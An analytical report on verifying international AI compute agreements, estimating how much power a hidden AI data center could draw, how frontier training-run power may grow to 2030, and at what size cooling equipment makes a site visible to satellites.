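# How Much Power a Single Hidden AI Data Center Could Draw

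## Measuring a site's power and deciding what counts as hidden

An AI data center is a building, or a group of nearby buildings, full of specialized chips that train and run AI systems. The chips need so much electricity that analysts usually give the size of a site in megawatts. Several groups have proposed international agreements to limit how much computing a state may devote to AI, and a state could cheat on any of them by declaring some of its data centers and hiding another. An inspector would eventually face an allegation such as "this country is running a secret AI site of 200 megawatts". The inspector would first have to ask whether the allegation is credible, meaning whether a site of that size could escape notice. The answer depends on what the 200 megawatts measure and on what "secret" means.

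### Why agreements depend on finding undeclared computing

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reviewed eight proposals and divided enforcement into three tasks: preventing prohibited uses of monitored chips, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that are not monitored. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the computing needed for a violation shrinks, because a smaller facility looks more like an ordinary building and has more ordinary buildings to blend in with. If the search fails, inspectors can monitor only the computing that a state has disclosed.

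The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) once concentrated on nuclear material that states had declared. After undeclared material turned up at undeclared locations in some of those states, the agency began a program in 1993 to check that declarations were complete as well as correct. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) likewise treats the search for secret facilities as separate from auditing the declared ones.

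In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) support both tracking chips from the factory and hunting for data centers. They would put more effort into tracking, partly because they think a state could hide a cluster of 5,000 chips. However, a state may already hold unrecorded chips, which tracking from the factory would miss.

### Power, energy and heat

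Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity, and energy is the amount it uses over time. A kilowatt (kW) is a thousand watts of power, a megawatt (MW) a million, and a gigawatt (GW) a thousand megawatts. A site that draws 100 MW for 90 days uses 100 × 24 × 90 = 216,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) of energy. Dividing energy by time gives average power. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts Seattle's consumption at about 9 million MWh a year, which, divided by the 8,760 hours in a year, is an average of roughly 1 GW. An inspector can't work out a site's power from an allegation about "a 200 megawatt-hour data center" unless it also gives the period over which the site used that energy.

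Much of the electricity that enters a site never reaches an AI chip. IT power is the part that goes to chips, servers and network equipment. Facility power is IT power plus everything else, mainly cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI has calculated the overhead for a site with recent Nvidia hardware at full load. For every watt the AI chips draw, their servers draw 1.53 watts, including the chips' share. Switches and management computers add 14%, and cooling, lighting and losses add another 40% to that total. The facility therefore draws 2.44 watts for each watt the AI chips use, so only about 41% of its power reaches them.

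The last of those multipliers is power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is facility power divided by IT power. Published PUE figures are usually annual averages. Google reported 1.09 for 2025, while the Uptime Institute, an industry body, found a mean of 1.44 among data centers of 30 MW and more. Epoch AI's *Methodology* instead uses peak PUE, which is facility capacity divided by IT capacity. This should be slightly higher than the annual average because cooling uses the most power on hot days. The default is 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. The 96 sites in Epoch AI's catalog have a total of 15.1 GW of IT capacity and 19.6 GW of facility capacity, a ratio of 1.3.

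The same group estimates that AI data centers typically average 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance, so a 100 MW site may average only 60 to 80 MW over a year. Engineers have to size transformers and chillers for peak load, while electricity bills follow average load, so an analyst who infers 70 MW from energy records and one who infers 100 MW from the equipment outside may be describing the same site. Peak facility power is the safer common measure, and a figure in megawatts is ambiguous unless it is labeled as peak or average.

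Nearly all of this electricity leaves the site as heat, because chips do no lasting mechanical work and store almost no energy, and the signals sent out over fiber carry very little. In a modern AI data center, a liquid coolant picks up the heat at the chip and passes it to water, which carries it to chillers or cooling towers outdoors. The load on that cooling equipment falls between IT power and facility power, since power supplies and lights add some heat. A secret site drawing 100 MW therefore has to get rid of about 100 MW of heat continuously.

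### From chips to megawatts

Chips differ in speed, so analysts count computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI takes a site's total peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, the number format it believes most frontier training uses, and divides by 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. The conversion to power is then:

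**facility power = number of H100e × IT kilowatts per H100e × PUE**

An H100 draws 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server and the network, which gives 1.27 kW of IT power per chip. Scher and Thiergart's estimate of about 6 MW for 5,000 H100s comes to 1.2 kW each, and Koopmanschap and Barten round down to 10 MW for 10,000, or 1 kW each. About 1.2 kW per chip is reasonable for hardware of the H100's generation.

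Newer hardware needs less power per H100e. Dividing IT power by H100e in Epoch AI's figures from late 2026 gives about 0.81 kW per H100e at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, and 0.85 kW at Colossus 2 in Memphis. A new chip may well draw more power than an H100, but its speed has risen more than its power draw. With a PUE of 1.3, the formula gives the following.

| Capacity (H100e) | IT power at 1.2 kW | Facility power at 1.2 kW | IT power at 0.8 kW | Facility power at 0.8 kW |
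|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 12 MW | 15.6 MW | 8 MW | 10.4 MW |
| 100,000 | 120 MW | 156 MW | 80 MW | 104 MW |
| 500,000 | 600 MW | 780 MW | 400 MW | 520 MW |

Changing the PUE to 1.2 or 1.4 changes these results by about 8%. Switching from older chips to newer ones changes them by a third, so learning which chips an alleged site could hold is more useful than learning its PUE. The secret 200 MW site could power about 128,000 H100e of older chips or 192,000 H100e of newer ones.

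The number of kilowatts per H100e will keep falling if the trend holds. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement in chip performance per watt of about 1.6 times a year, which would take 0.8 kW to 0.5 kW in one year and to about 0.3 kW in two. The amount of computing possible within a fixed bound in megawatts can therefore grow. This applies only to a state that can get the newest chips, however, and even a recently built site can have a higher ratio. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, one of the largest in the world, uses the company's own Trainium chips and works out at about 1.27 kW per H100e.

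The formula can also convert the limits in proposed agreements to power. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit clusters faster than 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations per second. In 8-bit arithmetic, these limits equal about 5,000 and 50,000 H100e, or roughly 5–8 MW and 50–80 MW of facility power. A third, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would start monitoring at 16 H100s. A cluster of that size draws about 25 kW, a quarter of what one modern rack of AI servers draws, so a search for large buildings will not find it.

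### Unnoticed, misidentified or undeclared

People use "hidden data center" for three different situations, and an estimate of power helps with only two of them.

An unnoticed site would be missing from every public list, but those lists are far from complete. Epoch AI estimates that its catalog covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in early December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Some of the gap is deliberate, because Epoch prioritizes the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It also says that many sites are smaller than 100 MW and that it will miss the more obscure ones. Absence from the catalog is therefore weak evidence that an alleged 50 MW site doesn't exist, but much stronger evidence for a site of a gigawatt.

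A misidentified site is in plain view, but analysts mistake it for something else, perhaps a factory or a data center that keeps tax records. Searchers have to tell it apart from other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, any of which could provide some cover. This category also includes an ordinary data center that a state has secretly filled with AI chips, because outsiders know about the building but not its use for AI.

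Undeclared use is a different problem, in which the site and its AI chips are known but what the chips are computing is secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats accounting for the use of known AI data centers and making sure that nobody has hidden ones as separate goals. The IAEA similarly distinguishes an undeclared facility from the misuse of a declared one, such as when an operator secretly irradiates uranium in a safeguarded reactor to make plutonium. A site's use can be unclear even in ordinary commerce, and Epoch AI often can't establish which company is renting the chips in a building it has measured closely.

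Undeclared use of a known data center can be hidden at any power level, because even the largest data center in the world could carry out a forbidden training run without adding cooling equipment. Detecting this requires evidence from inside the site, such as records of chip activity, network monitors, or meters whose readings inspectors can compare with the declared work. If someone alleges that a state "hid a 500 MW training run", the first question is whether they mean a secret building or a secret job in a known building, which is far more plausible.

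An upper bound on one site's power does not limit the total a state could hide, because the state could split the work among several sites. A single site here means one building or a cluster of nearby buildings that share a power supply and can work as one computer. Scher and Thiergart describe a state that divides 100,000 H100s among 20 places with 5,000 each. By the formula, each place would draw about 8 MW, and all 20 together would draw 156 MW.

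### What an upper bound has to state

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 MW, but that nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, or about 10 to 156 MW by the formula. These findings are consistent because the 10 MW threshold assumes that the owner makes no effort to hide, while the range assumes that the owner does. They acknowledge that the threshold also rests on a single open analysis. An upper bound, the largest facility power at which a hidden site remains credible, is meaningful only if it specifies that the owner is trying to hide, how long the site must stay hidden, what the searcher can use, and what chance of a miss is acceptable.

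The longer a hidden site exists, the more likely it is to be found. Suppose that each month of searching has a 10% chance of exposing a certain site. If the months are independent, the chance that the site is still secret after *n* months is 0.9ⁿ, which is 53% after six months and 8% after two years. The true chance is higher because real searches are less independent. An analyst who has labeled a building a warehouse will probably label it a warehouse again the next month. The builders also have to hide the construction, so the risk of exposure begins before the chips are running.

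How long a site must go undetected to count as hidden depends on what its owner needs the time for. The IAEA plans its inspections around the time a state would need to turn nuclear material into weapon components, which ranges from 7–10 days for plutonium metal to 3–12 months for low-enriched uranium. For an AI site, the natural deadline for detection is the end of the training run. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that detecting a run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning.

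*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) distinguishes national technical means, which need little or no access to the suspected state, from methods that need its approval and methods that depend on rules about the hardware. Satellites are a national technical means, but aircraft need permission to fly, and electricity records usually need a cooperative utility. On-site inspection could settle many doubtful cases, but Cold War experience suggests that visiting a site with abnormally high power use would be less straightforward than *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* assumes. Krass (1985), in a book for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), took it as an axiom that no state would knowingly let foreigners discover a violation on its territory. A right to inspect may still lower the bound,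 because the parties can agree, as Baker and colleagues suggest, to presume that a refusal conceals a violation.

The acceptable chance of missing a hidden site is partly a political choice. In 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Daley points out that each government based its number on how much doubt it would tolerate, not on seismology. Krass thought the only workable standard was to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond, and he warned that a system built to guarantee detection would be overwhelmed by ambiguous cases. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) similarly advises people designing AI agreements to avoid planning around the worst case.

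The IAEA states its targets as a required probability of detecting a given quantity of material within a given time. The same form would suit hidden data centers, for example "a site above *B* megawatts has less than a 5% chance of staying hidden for two years from a state that has satellites but no inspectors". *B* falls if the allowed chance is 50% instead of 5%, or if the state also has inspectors. If the chance of a miss must be zero, there may be no *B*, since no method of search is perfect.

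## How much power frontier training draws now and may draw by 2030

The most useful comparison for a secret 200 MW site is the power that the largest training runs use, because a site's power limits what its owner can train. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Analysts measure its size in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations, and a frontier training run is one of the largest of its time by that measure. Companies rarely publish how much power a run uses, but some have disclosed the type and number of chips, which outsiders can use to calculate it.

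### Estimating the power of one run

Grok 3 is the easiest large run to reconstruct. The company xAI (now SpaceXAI) released this language model in February 2025, after training it on about 100,000 H100 chips at its Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that Epoch AI prepared for the Electric Power Research Institute, has the figures for each step:

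1. An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 MW.
2. A common server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kW, or 1,275 watts per chip, which brings the total to 127.5 MW.
3. In a large cluster, networking and other overhead raise the figure to about 1,500 watts per chip, or 150 MW.

The result agrees with the site's peak capacity at the time, about 150 MW. Epoch AI has used a cruder method to estimate total AI power demand, multiplying the rated power of the chips by 2.5. For Grok 3 this gives 175 MW, so an estimate can be off by about a sixth even when the number of chips is right.

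These are peak figures. EPRI cites an estimate that AI servers average around 70% of their rated power, so Grok 3's training probably averaged about 105 MW. The training may have lasted around 120 days, in which case it used about 300,000 MWh (105 MW × 24 hours per day × 120 days).

When a company doesn't disclose its chips, analysts can work backward from the FLOP. Developers trained most models up to 2025 in 16-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 has a peak speed of about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, half its 8-bit speed. Large runs typically achieve 30–40% of the peak. At 35%, one H100 performs about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days. The calculation is then:

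**facility power = (training FLOP ÷ FLOP per chip during the run) × facility power per chip**

Training Grok 3 took about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Over 120 days each H100 would contribute 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the run would need about 111,000 chips and 167 MW. This is 11% more than the power estimate based on the chip count, which is good agreement for such a rough method. The method is much less reliable when the length of the run is unknown, because a run that lasts twice as long needs half as many chips. A developer willing to train for longer can therefore train the same model with much less power.

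### Runs from GPT-3 to 2026

OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a cluster that drew 22 MW, according to EPRI. In *Frontier training power draw*, a dashboard that uses Epoch AI's database of models, Poleg puts the largest training run at just over 100 MW, about 20 times the power used to train GPT-3 in 2020. That implies about 5 MW for GPT-3.

| Period | Model | Released | Training FLOP | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
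| History | GPT-3 | 2020 | — | about 5 MW (average) |
| History | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 22 MW |
| Recent | Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 150 MW |
| Recent | GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2–4 × 10²⁶ | 100–200 MW (calculated) |
| Recent | Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 150–300 MW |
| Recent | GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6 × 10²⁵ | about 30 MW (calculated) |

The two calculated entries assume 100 days of training on H100s, and either could easily be wrong by a factor of two. EPRI estimates GPT-4.5's training compute at roughly 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while *Power & grid demand*, a web page that republishes Epoch AI's data, lists about 4 × 10²⁶. The range for Grok 4 is wide because xAI doubled Colossus to 200,000 chips and about 300 MW during 2025, and it is unclear how many of those chips were running during training.

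There is no public evidence of a 2026 run larger than Grok 4, which Epoch AI still names as the largest known. Poleg's figure for August 2026 is still just over 100 MW, but that is average draw, so it is compatible with a peak of 150 MW. Missing public data is weak evidence that no larger run has happened. EPRI notes that public data trail the start of current runs by at least several months, and many developers don't disclose enough for anyone to estimate the power. The largest sites have also grown several times over since xAI trained Grok 4. The documented 150 MW is therefore best treated as a minimum for 2026.

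The largest training run could still draw far less power than the sites allow. GPT-5 apparently took less computing to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says that companies are using a lot of computing for experiments to find the best training recipes. A company that expects a better recipe soon has a reason to postpone its largest run.

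Power is also a poor guide to how capable a model is. A site's megawatts limit how much computing it can do, but capability also depends on the developer's methods. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 MW. According to EPRI, V3 matched or surpassed Meta's Llama 3 405B on benchmarks with around a tenth of the training compute.

### The largest sites at the end of 2026

Data on sites are much better than data on training runs, because a large building is harder to keep private. Epoch AI estimates the IT power of most sites from cooling equipment in satellite images, building permits and company disclosures. The table lists the five largest sites in Epoch AI's data from late November 2026. Facility power is IT power multiplied by a PUE of 1.3.

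| Site | IT power | Facility power | Capacity (H100e) | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,246 MW | 1,620 MW | 1,475,000 | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | 1,350 MW | 818,000 | Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 1,070 MW | 1,019,000 | OpenAI |
| Prometheus, Ohio | 676 MW | 880 MW | 770,000 | Meta |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 636 MW | 830 MW | 769,000 | OpenAI, Microsoft |

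The AI data center with the most power capacity changed during November, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). From November 6, New Carlisle was first and Colossus 2 second with 946 MW, the same as in June. Colossus 2 then gained 300 MW, bringing it to 1,246 MW. The order of the top two is uncertain because Epoch AI expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80% of the time. For Colossus 2, that factor gives a range of 890 to 1,740 MW.

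All five sites are in the United States, where Epoch AI's coverage is also best. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI acknowledges its catalog may have missed a record-holding site outside the United States.

Much larger sites are under construction. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 MW of IT power in 2028, and New Carlisle 1,925 MW. Epoch AI lists a planned site only once construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion. Announcements are much less reliable. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), Uptime Institute expects developers to build only half of the proposed data centers above 100 MW, and only half of those to reach their projected power, so about a quarter of the planned power would come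 into use.

### Why one run uses less than a whole site

Colossus 2 has 1,246 MW of IT power, but a frontier training run does not now draw that much, because commercial sites are also used to answer users' requests, run experiments and train smaller models, often for several companies. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and Cursor, and Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as the user of the original Colossus, where xAI trained Grok 3.

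Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Fairwater Atlanta could complete 23 runs of GPT-4's size every month. It could complete around 70 in the 90 to 100 days OpenAI took to train GPT-4, but no company needs that many, so the capacity goes to other uses.

Companies' spending follows a similar pattern. EPRI cites a report that OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion on training models in 2024, $2 billion on serving them and $1 billion on research computing. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that final training runs took less than 25% of the research and development computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's whole fleet grew from 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* takes these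 figures to be IT power. The roughly 30 MW calculated for GPT-5 would be a few percent of the fleet's power.

The gap between the power training runs use and the power the largest sites can supply seems to have widened. When xAI started training Grok 3 in 2024, the cluster took up essentially all of Colossus and had about 139 MW of IT power. That was almost 60% of the 237 MW at the largest AI data center at the time, Google's in Papillion, Nebraska. A run of the same power today would use about 11% of Colossus 2's capacity.

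A hidden site has no public customers, so its owner could devote all its power to one training run. An alleged site should therefore be compared with the power a training run draws, not with the capacity of a commercial site. A secret 150 MW site would have less than a tenth of the capacity of Colossus 2, but it could match the power used to train Grok 3.

### The forecast of August 2025

The most detailed public forecast of power per run is the one in the EPRI white paper. It puts the largest runs at 1–2 GW by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030. These are figures for peak facility power. The forecasters began with a simple relationship:

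**growth in power = growth in training computing ÷ (growth in run length × growth in energy efficiency)**

More computing requires more power, but longer runs spread the computing over more time and better chips do more work per watt. EPRI's figures for past growth are 4 times a year for computing, 1.26 times for run length and 1.4 times for efficiency. Together they imply that power grew by 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.27 times a year. Epoch AI directly measured growth of 2.2 times a year since 2018, so the relationship fits reasonably well.

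| Driver | Past growth per year | Assumed growth per year to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Training computing | 4.2 times since 2018 | 4.2 times (3.6–4.9) |
| Energy efficiency of hardware | 26–40% | 33–52% |
| Length of a run | 26–50% | 10–20% |

The most important assumption is that the computing used to train frontier models will keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. In its favor, computing has grown at a fairly steady rate since 2018 despite large changes in how developers build models, and larger runs have kept producing better models. The main argument against it is cost. EPRI cites an estimate that the cost of training a frontier model has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year, and if computing keeps growing at its recent pace, a single cluster could cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. The forecasters think fourfold annual growth will almost certainly end by the 2030s, and they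 treat its continuation to 2030 as a simplification.

Two newer developments could also slow the growth, but EPRI doubts that either will stop it soon. The first is reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and so shift some computing from training to use. These models still need training, however, and this training also improves with scale. The second is methods that get the same performance from less computing, such as DeepSeek's. Better methods have coexisted with larger training runs for a decade, since a company that can get more from each chip has more reason to buy chips.

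Efficiency improved by 26% a year across a broad set of 47 chips from 2010 to 2023, and by 40% a year across nine widely used AI chips since 2019. The forecasters used the average, 33%, as their low assumption. Their high assumption adds a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, which could double efficiency once. Spread over five years, that doubling raises the annual improvement to 52%.

The forecast departs most from past trends in how long training runs last. Many recent runs have lasted close to 100 days. If length kept growing by 26% a year, runs would last 400 days within six years. A run of more than 14 or 15 months makes little sense, because a competitor who started later with better chips and methods could finish at the same time with a better model. Competition favors even shorter runs. The forecasters therefore assumed that length would grow more slowly. If computing still grows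 by 4.2 times a year, developers will need larger clusters and more power to compensate.

Dividing 4.2 by the low assumptions (1.33 × 1.10) gives growth of 2.9 times a year, and dividing it by the high ones (1.52 × 1.20) gives 2.3. EPRI's forecast used random combinations from all three ranges and got a median of 2.6, with 80% of results between 2.2 and 2.9.

The 2030 range of 4 to 16 GW is wide mainly because small differences in growth compound. Five years of growth at 2.9 times a year produces almost exactly four times as much as five years at 2.2 times. EPRI's fitted trend reaches about 80 MW at the beginning of 2025, and multiplying that by 2.2⁵ and 2.9⁵ gives 4.1 and 16.4 GW. Starting instead from Grok 3's actual 150 MW would nearly double both ends of the range.

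The calculation also leaves out how the drivers affect one another. If runs stop getting longer, companies may accept slower growth in computing instead of building larger clusters. Power would then grow at closer to its historical rate of 2.2 times a year, and the total would be near the bottom of the range. The forecasters acknowledge this and add that they did not model limits on the power supply in detail. For both reasons, I would give more weight to the lower half of their range.

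A 2025 forecast of growth of 2.2 to 2.9 times a year from 80 MW would put the largest training run at about 390–670 MW at the end of 2026. No documented run draws close to that much power, although the sites could easily support a run that large.

### How fast the largest sites are growing

In September 2026, Epoch AI found that the record for IT power at a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, growing 2.3-fold a year. The record rose fourfold in 22 months, from 237 MW at Papillion in August 2024 to 946 MW at Colossus 2 in June 2026. If it had kept doubling every ten months, it would have reached about 1,370 MW by late November, slightly more than the actual figure of 1,246 MW.

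The growth rate in the ten-month trend falls within EPRI's range of 2.2–2.9 for training runs, but the trend describes the capacity of buildings, while EPRI's forecast describes the power a single run draws. The two could diverge for years if companies keep using new capacity to serve customers and run experiments.

The ten-month doubling time is also uncertain, because Epoch AI fitted the trend to only six records, two of which were set when New Carlisle exceeded its own previous record. The 90% interval for annual growth is 1.9–2.7 times. Varying the dates and power of the records within their likely errors widened this to 1.5–2.9 times.

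The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. Cottier (2026), in *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*, estimates growth of 3.3 times a year from a fit to ten records. Capacity has grown faster than power because new chips do more computing per watt. Dividing 3.3 by power's annual growth factor of 2.3 shows that computing per watt has grown about 1.4 times a year, close to the 40% improvement that EPRI found for leading AI chips.

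Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana to have 1,676 MW of IT power at the start of 2028, about a third more than Colossus 2 has today. Its projected computing capacity is 3.7 million H100e, two and a half times that of Colossus 2. Hyperion would therefore need about 0.45 kW per H100e, roughly half as much as Colossus 2.

### Extending the ten-month trend to 2030

If IT power doubled every ten months from the late-November figure of 1,246 MW for Colossus 2, it would grow about 13-fold in the roughly 37 months to January 2030, reaching 16.5 GW. With a PUE of 1.3, the site's facility power would be about 21.5 GW, well above the top of the EPRI forecast, 16 GW. Slower growth would give a much lower figure.

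| Growth per year from late 2026 | IT power, January 2030 | Facility power, January 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 times (ten-month doubling) | 16.5 GW | 21.5 GW |
| 1.9 times (bottom of the 90% interval) | 9.2 GW | 12 GW |
| 1.5 times | 4.4 GW | 5.7 GW |

The slowest rate comes from the sites now under construction. Epoch AI's projections for New Carlisle and Colossus 2 stay near the trend into early 2027, but the next three records, all in 2028, are about half what the trend predicts. When Epoch AI fitted separate lines to past and planned records, the planned ones grew by only 1.5 times a year, doubling about every 20 months. It calls this weak evidence of a slowdown because it rests on five sites with uncertain dates.

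Construction times make that evidence a little stronger for 2028 but useless for 2030. The largest sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years. Most sites that could set a record in early 2028 should therefore be visible already, and Epoch AI believes it has found most of them. A site that opens in 2030 may not need to break ground until 2028, so today's satellite images may not show it.

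Money is a more serious obstacle to a 21.5 GW site. EPRI estimates that $371 billion, the projected spending of the largest cloud companies on AI data centers in 2025, could buy up to 10 GW. It also expects power per dollar to stay roughly constant, because chips are improving at similar rates per watt and per dollar. At that rate, a 21.5 GW site would cost about $800 billion. Epoch AI projected that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to draw on reserves or raise outside money.

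A lack of money does not seem to be stopping construction yet. Epoch AI concluded in an August 2026 case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its computing costs are quadrupling each year. At present rates of spending, a leading company can afford a site of several gigawatts, but a 20 GW site would require a further large increase in spending.

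A 21.5 GW site would also take up an implausible share of the industry. Most of EPRI's projections put the world's AI data centers at 100–140 GW in total by 2030, so this one site would account for 15–21% of that. The seven-month trend would similarly put about 59 million H100e in one place by January 2030, almost three times Cottier's estimate of the number sold worldwide through 2025.

The grid is another constraint. Ostrovsky notes that the largest power plant in the United States can generate around 7 GW, so the extrapolated 21.5 GW site would need about three of them. EPRI thinks it may be extremely difficult to get more than a few gigawatts to one location. Developers already struggle at smaller scales, and in 2025 the largest cloud companies named capacity as their limiting factor in every quarterly earnings call, according to Latitude Media. Developers can avoid some delays by generating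 their own power. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data center online in 122 days, but the extrapolated site would need about 150 times as much power.

These limits apply to individual sites but not necessarily to training runs, since companies could connect several sites to train one model. Epoch AI calculated in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* that 10 GW of connected data centers could complete a run 100 times larger than Grok 4 in about 100 days. A 10 GW run across several sites therefore seems more plausible by 2030 than a single 20 GW site, though paying customers would still compete for the same chips.

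The ten-month trend describes the past two years well but is a poor basis for estimating 2030. It seems more believable that the largest site will then be about 6–12 GW, which corresponds to growth of 1.5–1.9 times a year.

### Frontier figures for 2026, 2028 and 2030

These figures are the peak facility power of the largest training run. The 2026 column is for December, and the others are for the start of the year, which the EPRI forecast appears to use.

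| Case | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 150 MW | 350 MW | 1.7 GW |
| Middle | 400 MW | 850 MW | 4 GW |
| High | 1.6 GW | 2.2 GW | 11.5 GW |

The low case assumes that no training run has yet exceeded the documented power draw of Grok 3's, and that power grows from there at the historical rate of 2.2 times a year. It is probably too low for 2026, given how much larger the sites have become, but it is based on a run that outsiders have been able to reconstruct.

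The middle case uses the same growth rate but starts from EPRI's fitted 80 MW at the beginning of 2025. It ends at the bottom of the published range for 2030. The sites planned for 2028 support this choice, because the largest would have enough power for an 850 MW training run and plenty left for other work. If growth instead matched EPRI's median of 2.6 times a year, the figures would be about 540 MW, 1.4 GW and 9.5 GW.

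The high case assumes that one training run uses all of the largest site, which is Colossus 2 in 2026 and Hyperion in 2028. The 2030 figure assumes that after Hyperion, the record for power at a single site goes back to growing 2.3 times a year. A run across several sites could draw more than the high case. In 2025 Anthropic predicted that frontier training would need networked clusters totaling 5 GW by 2027, more than twice the high figure for the start of 2028.

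The alleged 200 MW site could supply half the power of a middle-case training run in 2026, about a quarter in 2028 and a twentieth in 2030. More efficient chips would let the site do more computation with the same power, but other developers could install them too.

That comparison holds only while declared training keeps growing. If an agreement limited every declared run to the size of Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the owner of a hidden site would only have to exceed that limit, and the power needed to do so would fall as chips improved. If 150 MW was enough in 2025, efficiency gains of 33% a year would reduce the requirement to about 36 MW by 2030, and gains of 52% would reduce it to about 18 MW. A 50 MW hidden site would have little more than 1% of the power of a middle-case run in 2030 without a cap, but under the cap it could train a larger model than any the parties had declared.

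## At what size cooling equipment and waste heat reveal a site

A data center's cooling equipment normally stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that cooling is a useful clue to a site's power because the group often has little other information. Cooling is a poor clue for the smallest sites, because they can use the same air conditioners as a supermarket.

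### Cooling equipment from 0.1 to 1,000 MW

The first three rows of this table use manufacturers' designs and US government survey data that Koopmanschap and Barten compiled. The last two are rough calculations that assume 1 MW of cooling per chiller and 30 MW per tower, the capacity of each tower at a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska.

| Facility power | Usual cooling equipment | On ordinary buildings | In a satellite image |
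|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 MW | A few packaged air conditioners | 43% of US commercial buildings | Nothing unusual |
| 1 MW | One or two air-cooled chillers | Central chillers on 3% of US commercial buildings, which hold 19% of floor space | Long boxes on a roof or concrete pad |
| 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Cooling towers on 43% of US commercial buildings above 18,500 m², 3% of smaller ones | A large cooling plant beside a small building |
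| 100 MW | 3–4 very large towers or about 100 chillers | Mainly heavy industry | Rows of large fans or chillers |
| 1,000 MW | About 33 such towers or 1,000 chillers | Power stations and the largest industrial plants | Several huge buildings lined with cooling units |

A 0.1 MW site holds about 100 H100s. Vertiv, which makes data center equipment, sells a 12-meter container of this capacity. The container has two to six indoor cooling units and releases the heat through outdoor condensers shaped like those on shops and offices.

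At 1 MW, manufacturers' designs use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes with fans on top. Each has a capacity of a few hundred tons of cooling, at about 3.5 kW per ton, so one 300-ton unit can remove about 1 MW of heat. Hospitals, hotels and mid-size offices use the same machines, so an analyst could see the chiller at a 1 MW site but would have no reason to investigate it.

Cooling towers, which cool water by letting some of it evaporate, become economical somewhere between 5 and 10 MW. About 10,000 H100s fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square meters, and few buildings that small have a cooling tower, let alone a row of them. Koopmanschap and Barten think this mismatch would reveal a 10 MW site. The same towers would be much weaker evidence on a building ten times the size.

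Their argument also depends on the site having cooling towers. Stargate Abilene, for example, uses air-cooled chillers instead. A 10 MW site built the same way would have about ten chillers, which is a lot for a small building, but each would look like the chiller on a hospital. An image of a 10 MW site therefore gives an analyst reason to suspect a data center but may not be enough to confirm it.

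The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* advises using images in which each pixel covers 50 centimeters or less. The fans on a cooling tower are several feet across and easy to see at that resolution. Those on an air-cooled chiller are smaller and usually visible only when pixels cover less than 30 centimeters. Water-cooled chillers normally stand indoors, so only their cooling towers are visible.

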